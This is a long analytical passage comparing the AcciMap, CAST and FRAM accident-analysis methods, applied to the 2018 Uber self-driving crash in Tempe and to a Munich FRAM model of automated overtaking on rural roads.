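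That conclusion looks weaker now. The NTSB later found that Uber rarely reviewed its recordings of operators and that nobody evaluated the voluntary federal self-assessments. Arizona had set up an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it met only twice, and that neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any information from companies to monitor the safety of their testing. Feedback was therefore missing at every level of the control structure. The missing laws and standards were also control flaws, but a state that receives no information about testing has little basis for deciding what to require.

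The published analysis also lacks the most distinctive part of CAST. Stanton and colleagues sort flaws by a classification from Leveson's 2004 account of STAMP, which predates the handbook by 15 years. They say the method has a category for flawed mental models, but their list of flaws has no such entry, and their account of Tempe doesn't discuss any controller's mistaken beliefs. They also say the output has two stages, a control structure and then a closer analysis of key people in it, but they present only the first for Tempe. They do suggest that the pedestrian ignored the sign because the path lay on her preferred route and the sign was small and hard to see at night, but the other entries mostly state what somebody did not do.

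The Tempe analysis has the second of the handbook's five parts and some of the first and third. This is understandable in an appendix that applies eight methods to one crash. Stanton and colleagues list the time and knowledge needed to draw a control structure among the method's weaknesses. A summary from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), written for an exercise that tried several methods on the Moerdijk explosion, describes the expected result of CAST as a comprehensive model of all the factors and how they interact. Anyone who judges CAST by the published Tempe analysis will probably underrate it.

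### The driving software as a controller

The following example applies the third part of CAST to Uber's driving software and to the operator, using the NTSB's facts. It does not come from a published analysis. The loss is the pedestrian's death, the hazard is a test car on course to hit somebody, and the constraint is that the car must keep clear of people wherever they cross.

| | Driving software | Operator |
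|---|---|---|
| Safety responsibility | Keep the car clear of everything on the road | Watch the road and the software, and take over in an emergency |
| Unsafe control actions | No braking for the woman as she crossed; alert and gradual slowdown only 0.2 seconds before impact | No action until 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Flaw in process model | The woman is a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along the next lane | Probably that the car could cope without her |
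| Context | Rules that discarded tracking histories and delayed braking; Volvo's braking system switched off | Alone, on a familiar route, with no early alert and little supervision |
| Open question | What did the engineers know about how often labels changed? | What did she expect the car to do about a person in the road? |

In the software's control loop, the controlled process is the car's movement among other road users. The control actions are braking, steering and sounding the alert. Feedback comes from the lidar, radar and cameras, and the process model consists of each object's label, tracking history and predicted path.

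This separates a flaw in the process model from a flaw in the control algorithm, the rules that turn the process model into action. Two and a half seconds before impact, the process model contained a bicycle riding along the lane to the car's left. Braking for it would have been pointless, so the lack of braking followed from the model. The car was slowing slightly, but according to the NTSB this was because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the process model became roughly correct, with a bicycle in the car's own lane. From then on the flaw was in the control algorithm, which held back the brakes.

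Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". Recognising someone updates the process model, while reacting is the job of the control algorithm, so an engineer could fix either without changing the other. Better recognition would have given the car more time. Removing the delay would have let it brake harder in the last second or so, probably too late to avoid the pedestrian but perhaps in time to hit her at a lower speed.

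An analyst could place the learned part of the software, which very probably produced the labels, at more than one point in the control loop. Leveson notes that software may now also do the work of sensors. An analyst who draws the learned part as a sensor will count the changing labels as a feedback flaw, while one who draws it inside the controller will count them as a flaw in the process model. The crash is the same either way, so a tally of control flaws against feedback flaws partly reflects where the analyst drew the boundary.

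A program has no reasons for what it does, so the question of why its behaviour made sense must be asked of the people who built it. They are controllers in the development half of the structure. They control the software's behaviour through control actions such as writing rules, choosing training data and approving releases, and they get feedback from tests and the fleet's logs. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) treats the engineers who trained a patient-selection model in the same way.

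In the AcciMap, the cause of the changing labels had to remain a box marked "unknown", and the analyst could choose whether to ask what the engineers knew about them. CAST leads directly to that question, because the engineers are controllers and the analyst has to examine their feedback and process model. Good answers would show how Uber came to put an unstable recogniser and that rule in the same car. They would not explain why the sensor data from a woman pushing a bicycle produced the label "vehicle", because a control loop describes how a component's output affects the rest of the system without describing how the component produces it.

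### The operator as a controller

The premise that actions make sense to those who take them is harder to apply to the operator, who was breaking Uber's ban on phones. The analyst has to ask why it seemed safe to her to look down. She knew the route well from earlier trips with the software driving, and the car gave her no early warning. The NTSB also found no record of a pedestrian being hurt on that stretch of Mill Avenue in the previous ten years. All of this would have supported a belief that the car could manage on its own.

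But that belief is an inference from her behaviour. Stanton and colleagues record that she told police she had been monitoring the software's display and using neither of her phones, which her phone records contradict. The police were considering whether to prosecute, and Leveson's warning about blame applies because somebody in that position has strong reasons not to explain what she was thinking. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. That may be right if it means she knew how to operate the system, but a CAST analyst would still want to know what she expected it to do about a person in the road.

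Comparing the two controllers also reveals a flaw in coordination. One purpose of the one-second delay was to let the operator take over, which required her to be watching. The software had no way to check this because the vehicle did not monitor the driver's alertness, as Stanton and colleagues point out in another of their eight analyses. She seems to have relied on the software. Each controller depended on the other to do something it was not doing, as with the pilots and the thrust reversers in Moscow.

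In the fourth part of CAST, an analyst would look for the same pattern between departments. Uber developed the software and ran the test fleet, so it occupied both halves of the control structure. The operators' training covered jaywalkers but the software design did not, which is a failure of communication between those halves. Removing the second operator looks like another, since the software's designers were relying on an attentive human.

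Leveson observes that CAST recommendations often involve missing feedback. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and also added feedback by monitoring operators' attention in real time, which the NTSB said "begins to address" the weaknesses in the company's oversight. An improvement programme would then establish who receives that information, what they must do when an operator looks away, and whether distraction becomes rarer.

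### Influence without a chain of command

Stanton and colleagues object that CAST suits technical failures better than complex human and organisational ones, which are harder to place in the diagram. They add that CAST assumes the parties form a hierarchy, which they may not.

Their own control structure supports this. It places Volvo's agreement to let its safety system be disabled at the level of international context, above the federal government, yet Volvo had no authority over American regulators or Uber. Volvo and Uber were partners, and their agreement removed a layer of protection without either company controlling the other.

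Leveson replies that critics read "control" too narrowly. Leveson writes that the word "does not imply a rigid command and control structure", because policies, procedures, shared values and culture also control behaviour. Elsewhere Leveson counts insurance, the courts and individual self-interest as social controls.

This answer works well for Arizona. The governor probably wanted the investment that testing would bring, so Uber had influence over the state as well as the state over Uber. A CAST analyst can record that wish as part of the context for the state's decisions. The state's process model is also on record. A member of the oversight committee told investigators, in a statement quoted by IEEE Spectrum, that many of the laws in other states "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". The state collected no information that could have corrected this belief about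 the effects of regulation. An AcciMap box reading "Arizona's governor encourages testing" leaves out both the belief and the missing feedback.

The agreement between Volvo and Uber fits less neatly, but an analyst can treat it as a problem of coordination between two controllers at the same level. The race to release the first automated car is the worst fit. It pushed Uber towards testing early and cheaply, but nobody controlled it, so it has no controller, process model or feedback. An analyst can list it under economic pressure in the fourth part, but can't trace a control loop for it. The broad definition of control also makes the diagram less informative. If a permit and a shared attitude both count as control, a line in the diagram shows little about how strongly one party could affect another.

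Some practitioners have seen a need for more guidance on this side. Stringfellow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010), starts from the observation that complex systems are always under pressure to run in a high-risk state. The Moerdijk analysis suggests that thin results at the higher levels can also come from thin evidence. Leveson was able to describe how Dutch regulators, short of resources, mostly checked that companies had the right documents, but some of the reasons given for the decisions of Shell's managers are guesses, because the original investigators had not asked the managers about them.

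## FRAM on the Tempe crash and on automated overtaking

FRAM analysts first describe how a job gets done when nothing goes wrong, then ask how its usual variations could combine to cause harm. Analysts who use AcciMap or CAST instead start from an accident and look for what went wrong. For the Tempe crash, a FRAM analyst would ask how Uber's cars and operators handled people crossing mid-block on earlier trips, as well as why they failed to on March 18.

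### Success and failure from the same work

One of FRAM's four principles is the equivalence of successes and failures, meaning that things go right and wrong in basically the same way, according to FRAM's website. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the process behind it was faulty. Another principle, approximate adjustments, explains why. Instructions never quite fit the conditions of work, so people depart from them, as Rasmussen also observed. Because people are usually short of time or information, their adjustments are only roughly right, but most of the time that is good enough.

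The principles of emergence and functional resonance concern how ordinary variations combine. Suppose one driver pulls out a little late, another is going a little fast and a third is following a little too closely. All three do this every week without harm, and an analyst who examined them one at a time would find nothing that explained a collision. In FRAM, the collision emerges when the variations coincide and reinforce one another. "Resonance" comes from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can build up into a large swing.

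A white paper from NHS England (2015) applies this thinking to hospitals. It argues that clinical work has to be variable and flexible, and that things go right because staff adjust to the conditions they find, not because they behave as they are supposed to.

The equivalence of success and failure is easiest to doubt for hardware, since a snapped cable differs from a sound one. It suits a learned component better, since an object recogniser's mistakes are part of its normal operation. But a recogniser doesn't adjust to circumstances as a nurse or a driver does. Until its developers retrain it, its labels vary mainly because its input data vary.

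### Functions, couplings and variation

The analyst first lists the functions that the work needs in order to succeed. A function is an activity, such as braking for an obstacle, whoever or whatever carries it out. Each has up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for braking |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | An obstacle ahead |
| Output | What it produces | A slower car |
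| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | Brakes switched on and able to respond |
| Resource | What it uses while it runs | Brake pressure, tyre grip |
| Control | What guides or limits it | Training, or a limit on braking force |
| Time | Constraints on when it happens | The seconds left before impact |

On the diagram, each function is a hexagon with one corner for each aspect. A coupling is a line from the output of one function to a different corner of another function. Seeing an obstacle, for example, provides the input for braking. In *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) also separate foreground functions from background functions. The analyst studies the foreground functions, which may vary a good deal, and treats background functions, such as road markings, as stable. They advise against relying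 on manuals alone, because the way people imagine work differs from the way they do it.

Next, the analyst describes how each output can vary. In the simple version of the method, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The analyst then traces this variation through the couplings to downstream functions, which may pass it on unchanged, amplify it or damp it. For example, a driver who sees an obstacle late damps the variation if they have left a large gap and amplifies it if they are tailgating.

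Finally, the analyst looks for ways to manage the variation. FRAM's introduction recommends monitoring how resonance develops, damping variation that may lead to unwanted outcomes and amplifying variation that may lead to good ones. Eliminating variation altogether would be a mistake, because the same adjustments that occasionally contribute to accidents usually prevent them.

In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) warns users of the practical guide that they need to understand the theory behind the method and have experience using it.

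### The published Tempe model

Stanton and colleagues drew a 13-function FRAM model of the crash and found that seven functions did not behave as safe operation required. The pedestrian apparently did not read the sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic. The car had trouble classifying her, did not warn the driver and could not control itself in an emergency. The driver did not monitor the road adequately or take control before the collision. That is eight shortcomings for seven functions, so two presumably belong to the same function, perhaps control of the vehicle.

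The result is closer to a list of failures than to the procedure described above. Stanton and colleagues write that the remaining functions "performed normally". This treats variability as a departure from the normal, but their summary of FRAM calls variability "both normal and necessary". They don't say which outputs came late and which were imprecise, or explain how variation in one function affected the next. Like their AcciMap, their FRAM model relies on the early account of the crash.

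The published model shows three failures by the pedestrian but leaves out how people normally crossed this stretch of Mill Avenue, which has no pavements. In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, though a music event nearby probably raised the figure. People often crossed the road, and the ten-year record without injuries suggests that they usually did so safely, presumably because walkers judged gaps in the traffic and drivers slowed down or steered round them. A FRAM analyst would include those adjustments in the model and ask which were absent on the night of the crash. The model would then show that the pedestrian crossed as people ordinarily did, but met a driver that did not behave as drivers there usually do.

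The published model includes only the pedestrian, the vehicle and the driver. Stanton and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the method, which they say does not cover government and regulators. But FRAM has no levels, so it does not exclude them either, and an analyst can reach them through the control aspect. Asking what controlled the operator's attention to the road leads to another function, the supervisors' review of cabin recordings, which usually did not happen. Asking what controlled the supervisors leads to Uber's management, and eventually to the state of Arizona. However, a FRAM diagram has no row for government that an analyst would see was empty, so an analyst can stop at the car without noticing that anything is missing.

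### Labelling, tracking and braking

The following example uses the NTSB's facts to describe five functions inside the car. It does not come from a published analysis. Times are measured back from the impact.

| Function | Main couplings | Timing of output | Precision of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the object | Input: readings from radar, lidar and cameras | On time (first label at 5.6 seconds) | Imprecise: vehicle, other and bicycle, never pedestrian |
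| Record its movement | Input: detected positions. Precondition: an unchanged label | Repeatedly interrupted | Imprecise: histories of about a second at most |
| Predict its path | Input: the label. Resource: the recorded movement | Too late (in the car's lane at 1.2 seconds) | Imprecise until then: standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| Brake in an emergency | Input: a predicted collision. Control: limits on braking. Time: one-second hold | Too late (0.2 seconds) | Imprecise: a gentle slowdown |
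| Take over from the software | Input: sight of the hazard, or an alert. Resource: the operator's attention | Too late (0.02 seconds) | Steering only, with no braking until after the impact |

The first thing to vary was the software's label for the object. The software combined data from three kinds of sensor, ranking some above others and favouring recent detections. These rules may explain the first change, when lidar's "other" replaced radar's "vehicle", but they can't explain the later changes, because every later label came from lidar.

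The tracking rule then amplified the variation, because each change of label erased evidence that could have corrected a wrong prediction. The car travelled nearly 90 metres between first detecting the woman and predicting a collision.

However, keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle" and built up a record of her movement, but it still predicted that she would ride along the next lane. Either a second was too short to reveal the crossing, or the software gave more weight to the goal attached to the label than to the record. An analyst who proposed to damp the variation at this point would want to examine how the software weighed the goal against the record.

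The late prediction went to the braking function, where the one-second hold delayed braking further. This function's control aspect also includes a limit on jerk, the rate at which braking changes, which Uber set at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the car had left when the hold began. A rough calculation suggests that removing the hold alone would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the hold and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed below 25 mph, even with the late prediction.

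The takeover function had worked earlier on the same trip. According to the NTSB, about 19 minutes before the crash the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. If it had sounded when the hold began, she would have had 1.2 seconds, less than half the time she had taken before. One routine takeover is weak evidence of how fast she could have reacted in an emergency, but it suggests that a better-timed alert would have helped only if the software had also predicted the collision earlier.

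The crash fits the idea of functional resonance only partly. The woman's crossing and the operator's downward glances were ordinary variations. The changing labels probably were too, though the NTSB does not report how often labels changed on other drives. But the software applied the one-second hold and the rule that erased the history in the same way on every trip. They determined how much harm the variations could do, so they belong in the model as a fixed delay and an amplifying response. Describing the whole crash as a chance combination of everyday variations would make Uber's design decisions look more accidental than they were.

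The hold also illustrates the equivalence of success and failure. On trips with a false alarm and an empty road, it would have worked as intended by preventing needless hard braking. Removing it could in principle have brought that braking back. Uber told the NTSB that this had not happened, but by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed many other things.

Uber also began keeping the tracking history, which damped the variation. Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving damped it too. To make that possible, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which of the two braking systems would take priority. A FRAM analyst would probably add monitoring, such as a count of how often the label of a single object changes. Uber could have calculated this from the fleet's logs before the crash, and a high count on Mill Avenue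 would have been a warning even though every trip there had ended safely.

### A model of overtaking

Niklas Grabbe's research at the Technical University of Munich provides evidence about ordinary driving that a crash report lacks. Grabbe and colleagues argue that drivers prevent accidents as well as cause them, and that nobody knows how many they prevent, because researchers collect data on crashes and seldom on uneventful trips. They therefore dispute the common argument that automated cars should remove about 90 per cent of crashes because human error causes that share. A machine that replaced the driver would also have to prevent the accidents that drivers now prevent.

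They chose overtaking on a rural road. In Germany, 58 per cent of fatal accidents in 2018 happened on rural roads, and overtaking causes by far the largest share of collisions with oncoming vehicles there. In their scenario, a driver in a hurry is stuck behind a car doing 80 km/h on a straight, dry road with a limit of 100. Another car follows, and traffic is approaching in the opposite lane. The five stages of the manoeuvre are following, swerving out, passing, merging back and settling into the lane. In one version a person drives the overtaking car, and in the other an automated system drives it without needing a person as backup (level 4 on the industry's scale). People drive all the other cars.

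To find the functions, the researchers started from an existing task analysis of driving, which drew on sources such as the British Highway Code. They then watched ten people drive the scenario in a simulator from the position of each of the four cars. The participants thought aloud on one run, and the researchers stopped another run five times to ask them what they would do next. Two researchers built separate models and merged them, and seven specialists in human factors reviewed the result over several meetings. The finished model has 799 couplings and 285 functions, 75 of which are background functions.

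Grabbe and colleagues use the same model for the person and the machine. They assume that both have to perform the same functions, such as judging the distance to an oncoming car, and differ only in how their performance varies. This assumption makes the comparison possible and is reasonable at a coarse enough level. It may fit less well where a single learned component turns camera images directly into steering, because such a component might have no separate distance estimate to rate as late or imprecise.

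### Scoring the variation

For human drivers, the researchers ran a second simulator study with 30 people and an eye-tracker. It reliably measured only a few functions, mainly actions such as keeping in lane. They could not observe most of what drivers perceived or decided, so they interviewed another 30 people. The interviewees estimated how often they performed each task too early, on time, too late or not at all, and how precisely they performed it. Grabbe and colleagues modelled these questions on an earlier FRAM study in neurosurgery.

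The researchers had no public data for automated cars, so they asked 12 experts, most of them from German carmakers and suppliers, to choose the single most likely timing and precision for each function, given the technology of about 2021 and its expected short-term development. Six experts answered each question, and the researchers combined their choices into a distribution.

These two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. A driver who says "on time nine times out of ten" describes variation from one occasion to the next. Six experts who each choose one answer describe the system's typical performance, and any spread in their answers reflects disagreement among them. If a machine were late one time in ten, all six could correctly choose "on time", and the model would show no lateness. The model would show variation that did not exist if the machine behaved consistently but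 the experts disagreed about how. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data, but this mismatch could distort the comparison in either direction.

They then turned the descriptions into numbers. For timing, "on time" scores 1, "too early" 2, "too late" 4 and "not at all" 5. For precision, "precise" scores 1, "acceptable" 3 and "imprecise" 5. The variability of an output is its average timing score multiplied by its average precision score. Suppose that a function is on time in 90 per cent of cases and too late in 10 per cent, and precise in 20 per cent and acceptable in 80 per cent:

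- Timing: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3
- Precision: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6
- Variability of the output: 1.3 × 2.6 = 3.38

Scores range from 1 for a perfect function to 25 for the worst. Each coupling multiplies the score by one factor for timing and one for precision. A factor is 2 if the receiving function amplifies the variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps it. A coupling that amplifies both would raise a score of 3.38 to 13.52, and one that damps both would lower it to about 0.85.

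The last step accounts for a function's position in the network. The researchers calculated two weights for every function, one for its influence on others and one for its exposure to them. The weights came from eight measures, including how many couplings a function has, how many other road users it affects and how often it bridges other functions. They multiplied each coupling's score by the influence of the sending function and the exposure of the receiving one. Adding up the resulting scores for a function's couplings shows how critical it is, and adding up the totals for all the functions gives a total for the system.

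Grabbe and colleagues weighted the eight measures by judgement, from 4 for the number of couplings down to 1 for feedback loops, and say the weights still need testing against evidence. Giving feedback loops the lowest weight is odd, because they are much of the reason for using a systemic method. The total score also has no natural unit. A higher score means that more variation is passing between influential functions, but nobody has shown how it relates to the probability of a crash.

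### How drivers and machines differed

| | Human driver | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranking risk functions | 23 | 22 |
| Where these risks mostly lie | Actions | Perception and judgement |
| Functions with high variability | 5 | 25 |
| Share of all functions in the critical range | 19% | 26% |
| A leading example | Keeping a safe distance | Observing oncoming traffic |

The automated system had higher total variability than human drivers, with by far the largest gap in the following stage, when a driver has to decide whether to overtake. The automated system's leading risks mainly involved perception and judgement, while none of the leading risks for human drivers involved perception and only about a fifth involved judgement.

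The model also shows which other functions each weakness affects. A human driver's variable distance from the car in front has 12 outgoing couplings, nine of them to the driver behind, who can damp the variation by hanging back or amplify it by following too closely. The machine's observation of oncoming traffic has 11 outgoing couplings, all within the overtaking car. Five of the functions it affects run at the same time as the observation, including judging the gap ahead of the slower car and anticipating that car's course. Most of these five also vary a good deal, and all of them feed into the decision on whether it is safe to overtake. A list of the machine's weaknesses would not show that they converge on this decision, and that is the strongest argument here for such a large model.

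In this model, some functions vary little but have a large influence. For example, human drivers seldom misjudge whether they can overtake safely, but when they do, the effects spread widely. Accident statistics partly support this. Overtaking despite oncoming traffic is the most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents on German rural roads, at 42 per cent, and errors in rejoining the lane come third, at 14 per cent. Both functions are influential in the model, but it does not reproduce the second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear, at 19 per cent.

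The model also does not reproduce inattention, a frequent factor in accidents, because it has no separate function for paying attention. Grabbe and colleagues say that other functions include it implicitly. That would be a serious gap in a model of the Tempe crash, because the operator's glances at her phone affected everything she was supposed to do and would be hard to see if they were spread over dozens of functions.

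Based on these results, the researchers recommend against automating the whole manoeuvre until reliable full automation exists. They would give the human driver most of the work while following and passing, and the machine most of it in the other three stages. The two would share 12 per cent of functions. Overall, the driver would do more of the perceiving and judging, and the machine more of the acting.

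This proposal needs more testing. The Tempe operator also had to watch while a machine drove, and she stopped watching. The Munich scheme might hold the driver's attention better by giving them regular decisions to make, but Grabbe and colleagues did not analyse the new division of labour with their model. They recognise that it would create new functions, that information could get lost between driver and machine, and that complacency could cancel the benefits. They also suspect that untrained drivers would find such a detailed division confusing.

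Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The 30 people in their second simulator study were students and research staff aged 21 to 30, and drivers have limited insight into their own performance. The model covers one straight road in good weather, and the researchers expect the results to change on a bend or in rain. The model also took a long time to build. The estimates for automation date from about 2021, so they can't be used to judge how well automated cars overtake now.

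The study formed part of a doctoral thesis, Grabbe (2024), *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, with Hollnagel as one of the examiners. It calls resilience engineering, including FRAM, "an invaluable and essential missing approach" to assessing automated driving. The overtaking model is good evidence for a more modest claim, that FRAM can reveal dependencies between driving tasks. It is much weaker evidence about whether people or machines performed those tasks better, because that result depends on self-reports, expert guesses and untested weights.

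### Before accidents and after them

FRAM began as a way of explaining accidents and first stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model. Hollnagel's 2008 presentation, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, marks the change of name. According to guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2024), analysts can now use FRAM on events, risks or system designs, looking backwards or forwards.

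They have done both from early on. The *Practice* page of FRAM's website lists an analysis of the loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261, and other early work on the site includes a study of the crash of Comair flight 5191 and a risk assessment for transporting nuclear fuel. The research has since grown, and in *Framing the FRAM* (2020), Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues reviewed more than 1,700 documents. Health care has become one of FRAM's main fields. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method as a health care research methodology* (2022), a review of that work, describes researchers using FRAM to map how care happens and how variation can strengthen or compromise the results, which they can study in ordinary work without waiting for an accident.

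Several features of FRAM favour using it before accidents, though such lists don't show whether analysts now use it more before accidents than after them. A FRAM model describes what has to go right, so an analyst can build one for a system that has never failed or doesn't exist yet. Grabbe and colleagues recommend using it at the very start of product development, when a poor division of work between person and machine is still easy to change. An investigator, by contrast, usually has detailed records of the accident but little information about normal operation. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash gives the software's labels to a tenth of a second, but not how often they changed on drives when nobody was hurt.

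FRAM can also take a lot of work. The Munich researchers enlisted up to 89 simulator drivers, interviewees, experts and reviewers to model one manoeuvre lasting less than a minute. A carmaker might spread that effort over years of development, but investigators with a queue of crashes could hardly repeat it for each one. Investigators also have to direct recommendations to particular organisations, which an AcciMap makes easier by placing every factor at a level. As a compromise, Grabbe and colleagues suggest that analysts draw small FRAM models of real accidents from the official reports and use them to check the larger model of normal driving.

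Evidence about ordinary performance may be easier to collect for automated systems than for people. The Munich researchers had to ask drivers how well they perceived an oncoming car, because a simulator and an eye-tracker could not measure this. Uber's software recorded each label and predicted path as it drove. A developer with such logs could measure how often each output was late or changed over thousands of trips, and replace the experts' estimates with observed frequencies. Grabbe and colleagues could not do this because carmakers had not published the data. After a crash, an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation to do it.

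## How the methods were scored and whether analysts agree

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash to help choose a method for investigating road accidents in Britain, where about 1,700 people were dying on the roads each year. Britain had national bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents, but none for road accidents. In June 2018 the government announced £480,000 for the RAC Foundation to lead a trial of new approaches, and the foundation commissioned Stanton to advise on a method. The team compared eight methods and recommended AcciMap, together with its actor map.

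### Eight methods and one crash

The foundation's call for proposals listed four methods: AcciMap, CAST, fault trees and HFACS, which sorts human errors and the conditions behind them into fixed categories. Stanton added FRAM and three others after reading recent research and talking to collision analysts. The team applied all eight to the crash, using preliminary evidence.

They then rated the methods on four sets of criteria. Rasmussen's six levels and his seven "tenets" about how accidents happen, both from his 1997 paper, make up two of the sets. The other two cover methodological matters, such as complexity and evidence of reliability, and practical ones, such as ease of use and training time.

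The ratings are expert judgements. Three of the four authors, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, made them, drawing on 68 years of combined experience in human factors and on the analyses they had just carried out. They did not report timings or trials with other users. Stanton and colleagues gave the three methods these ratings:

| Criterion | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered (of 6) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
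| Tenets covered (of 7) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Complexity | Low | High | High |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Low |
| Time needed | Low | High | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | High |
| Applicability to road crashes | High | High | Low |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | N/A | N/A |

CAST's score of five tenets is inferred from Stanton and colleagues, who write that most methods covered five and name only AcciMap, FRAM and a method called Bow-Tie as exceptions. Reliability matters for any method, so a reliability rating of "N/A" (not applicable) presumably means they knew of no evidence to rate.

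AcciMap and CAST cover the same levels and suit road crashes equally well. AcciMap therefore scores higher than CAST mostly because it is simpler and quicker to use. FRAM scores lower than both on nearly every criterion.

### How well the verdict for AcciMap holds up

According to the seven tenets, accidents involve several contributing factors, several actors, interactions between the factors, poor integration between levels, poor communication and feedback, a gradual migration from safe to unsafe performance, and several triggering events that coincide. Stanton and colleagues judge that AcciMap covers all of these except migration, which they say would need a diagram that shows change over time.

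Both the tenets and AcciMap come from Rasmussen's framework, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's high score is perhaps "no surprise". They defend the test by describing the tenets as widely accepted, but the scores still mainly reflect how closely each method follows Rasmussen's theory. FRAM would presumably have scored highest on a test built from its own principles, such as the equivalence of successes and failures.

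The raters were also judging their own analyses. Familiarity is a more plausible source of bias than favouritism, because Salmon and Stanton had both published AcciMap analyses years earlier, and people tend to find a method easy once they have used it often. Favouritism seems unlikely because Stanton had helped create one of the eight methods, EAST-BL, and the team rated its applicability to road crashes as low.

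Stanton and colleagues support their verdict by citing earlier comparisons from outdoor activities, defence, rail and road freight, which they say also found AcciMap superior. Salmon and Stanton themselves led the outdoor and defence studies. The rail study supports the claim less than the citation suggests. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) examines the 2007 derailment of an express train at Grayrigg in north-west England, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points (movable rails that direct trains from one track to another) that had come apart after a supervisor forgot to inspect them.

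Underwood and Waterson applied AcciMap, CAST and a model that Australian investigators use. They found that AcciMap put the whole accident on one readable diagram, while CAST spread its findings over several documents and took about twice as long. But they also found CAST represented the ideas of systems theory more clearly and guided the analyst through them. They judged AcciMap's reliability low and CAST's moderate, because AcciMap came with little guidance. They described the choice of method as a trade-off and did not rank AcciMap first.

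In the Tempe study, Stanton and colleagues scored AcciMap as representing communication and feedback, but Underwood and Waterson found that the Grayrigg AcciMap left out how missing feedback affected managers' decisions.

The strongest arguments for AcciMap are practical. A new road investigation body would have to train many analysts and explain its findings to people outside the field, so it would benefit from a quick, readable method. Speed and readability matter less to investigators who have a year to study one serious accident.

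### The diagrams against the final findings

The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, after Stanton and colleagues had finished their analysis. The table below compares the main findings in that report with the three published diagrams. This comparison does not come from a published study.

| NTSB finding | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator not watching the road | Yes | Partly (weak safeguards against phone use) | Yes |
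| Pedestrian crossing away from the crosswalk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No early alert to the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo's braking system switched off | Yes | Yes | In the accompanying text only |
| Software changing the pedestrian's label | Partly ("3rd attempt") | Partly ("early misclassification") | Partly (trouble classifying obstacles) |
| Loss of the second operator | Partly (one driver on long shifts) | No | No |
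| Too little state oversight | Partly (states allow testing) | Yes | No |
| No compulsory federal safety assessment | No | Partly (no regulations for testing) | No |
| Supervisors rarely reviewing cabin video | No | No | No |
| No safety division or formal safety plan | No | No | No |
| Tracking history discarded when the label changed | No | No | No |
| No goal of crossing mid-block | No | No | No |
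| One-second hold on braking | No | No | No |

The AcciMap and CAST diagrams each include at least part of seven of these 13 findings, and the FRAM diagram and its text include part of five. A different list would give different totals, so which findings the diagrams include matters more than how many. All three diagrams show what the operator, the pedestrian and the car did in the last few seconds. None shows the software rules that made the changing labels so dangerous, or the weak safety management that left those rules unexamined.

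The CAST diagram comes closest on federal regulation, with an entry for the lack of rules on testing. The NTSB similarly recommended that NHTSA impose requirements on companies testing or planning to test developmental automated driving systems, as quoted in NHTSA's letter to the board (NHTSA, 2020).

One recommendation also rests on a factual error. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no lighting and proposed better lighting, but the NTSB reports that street lights illuminated the road. The lights may still have lit the pedestrian poorly.

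*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) also studied the crash but used none of the three methods. Macrae reviewed 48 public documents, including 18 from the NTSB, Uber's own safety reviews and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled every relevant factor, grouped similar ones and identified 24 patterns of risk in five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic domain covers what a company knows about its system and how it learns more.

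Macrae's study confirms the main gaps in the diagrams, but not independently, because it draws heavily on NTSB documents. It includes the discarded tracking history, the hold on braking, the missing safety plan and the poor supervision of operators. It also supports treating the race to release the first automated car as a factor, which Stanton and colleagues did in their AcciMap but the NTSB did not in its probable cause. Uber's former chief executive had said that if the company was not among the first, "Uber is no longer a thing".

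The epistemic domain is almost entirely missing from the three diagrams. According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber took several days to review some near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. A manager warned that the fleet had outgrown the staff available to study such events. Uber had also disbanded a group of drivers who tested the cars in difficult situations, and it put little effort into simulation. Leaving this out of an analysis of a test programme is a serious omission, because companies test cars on the road to learn about their weaknesses.

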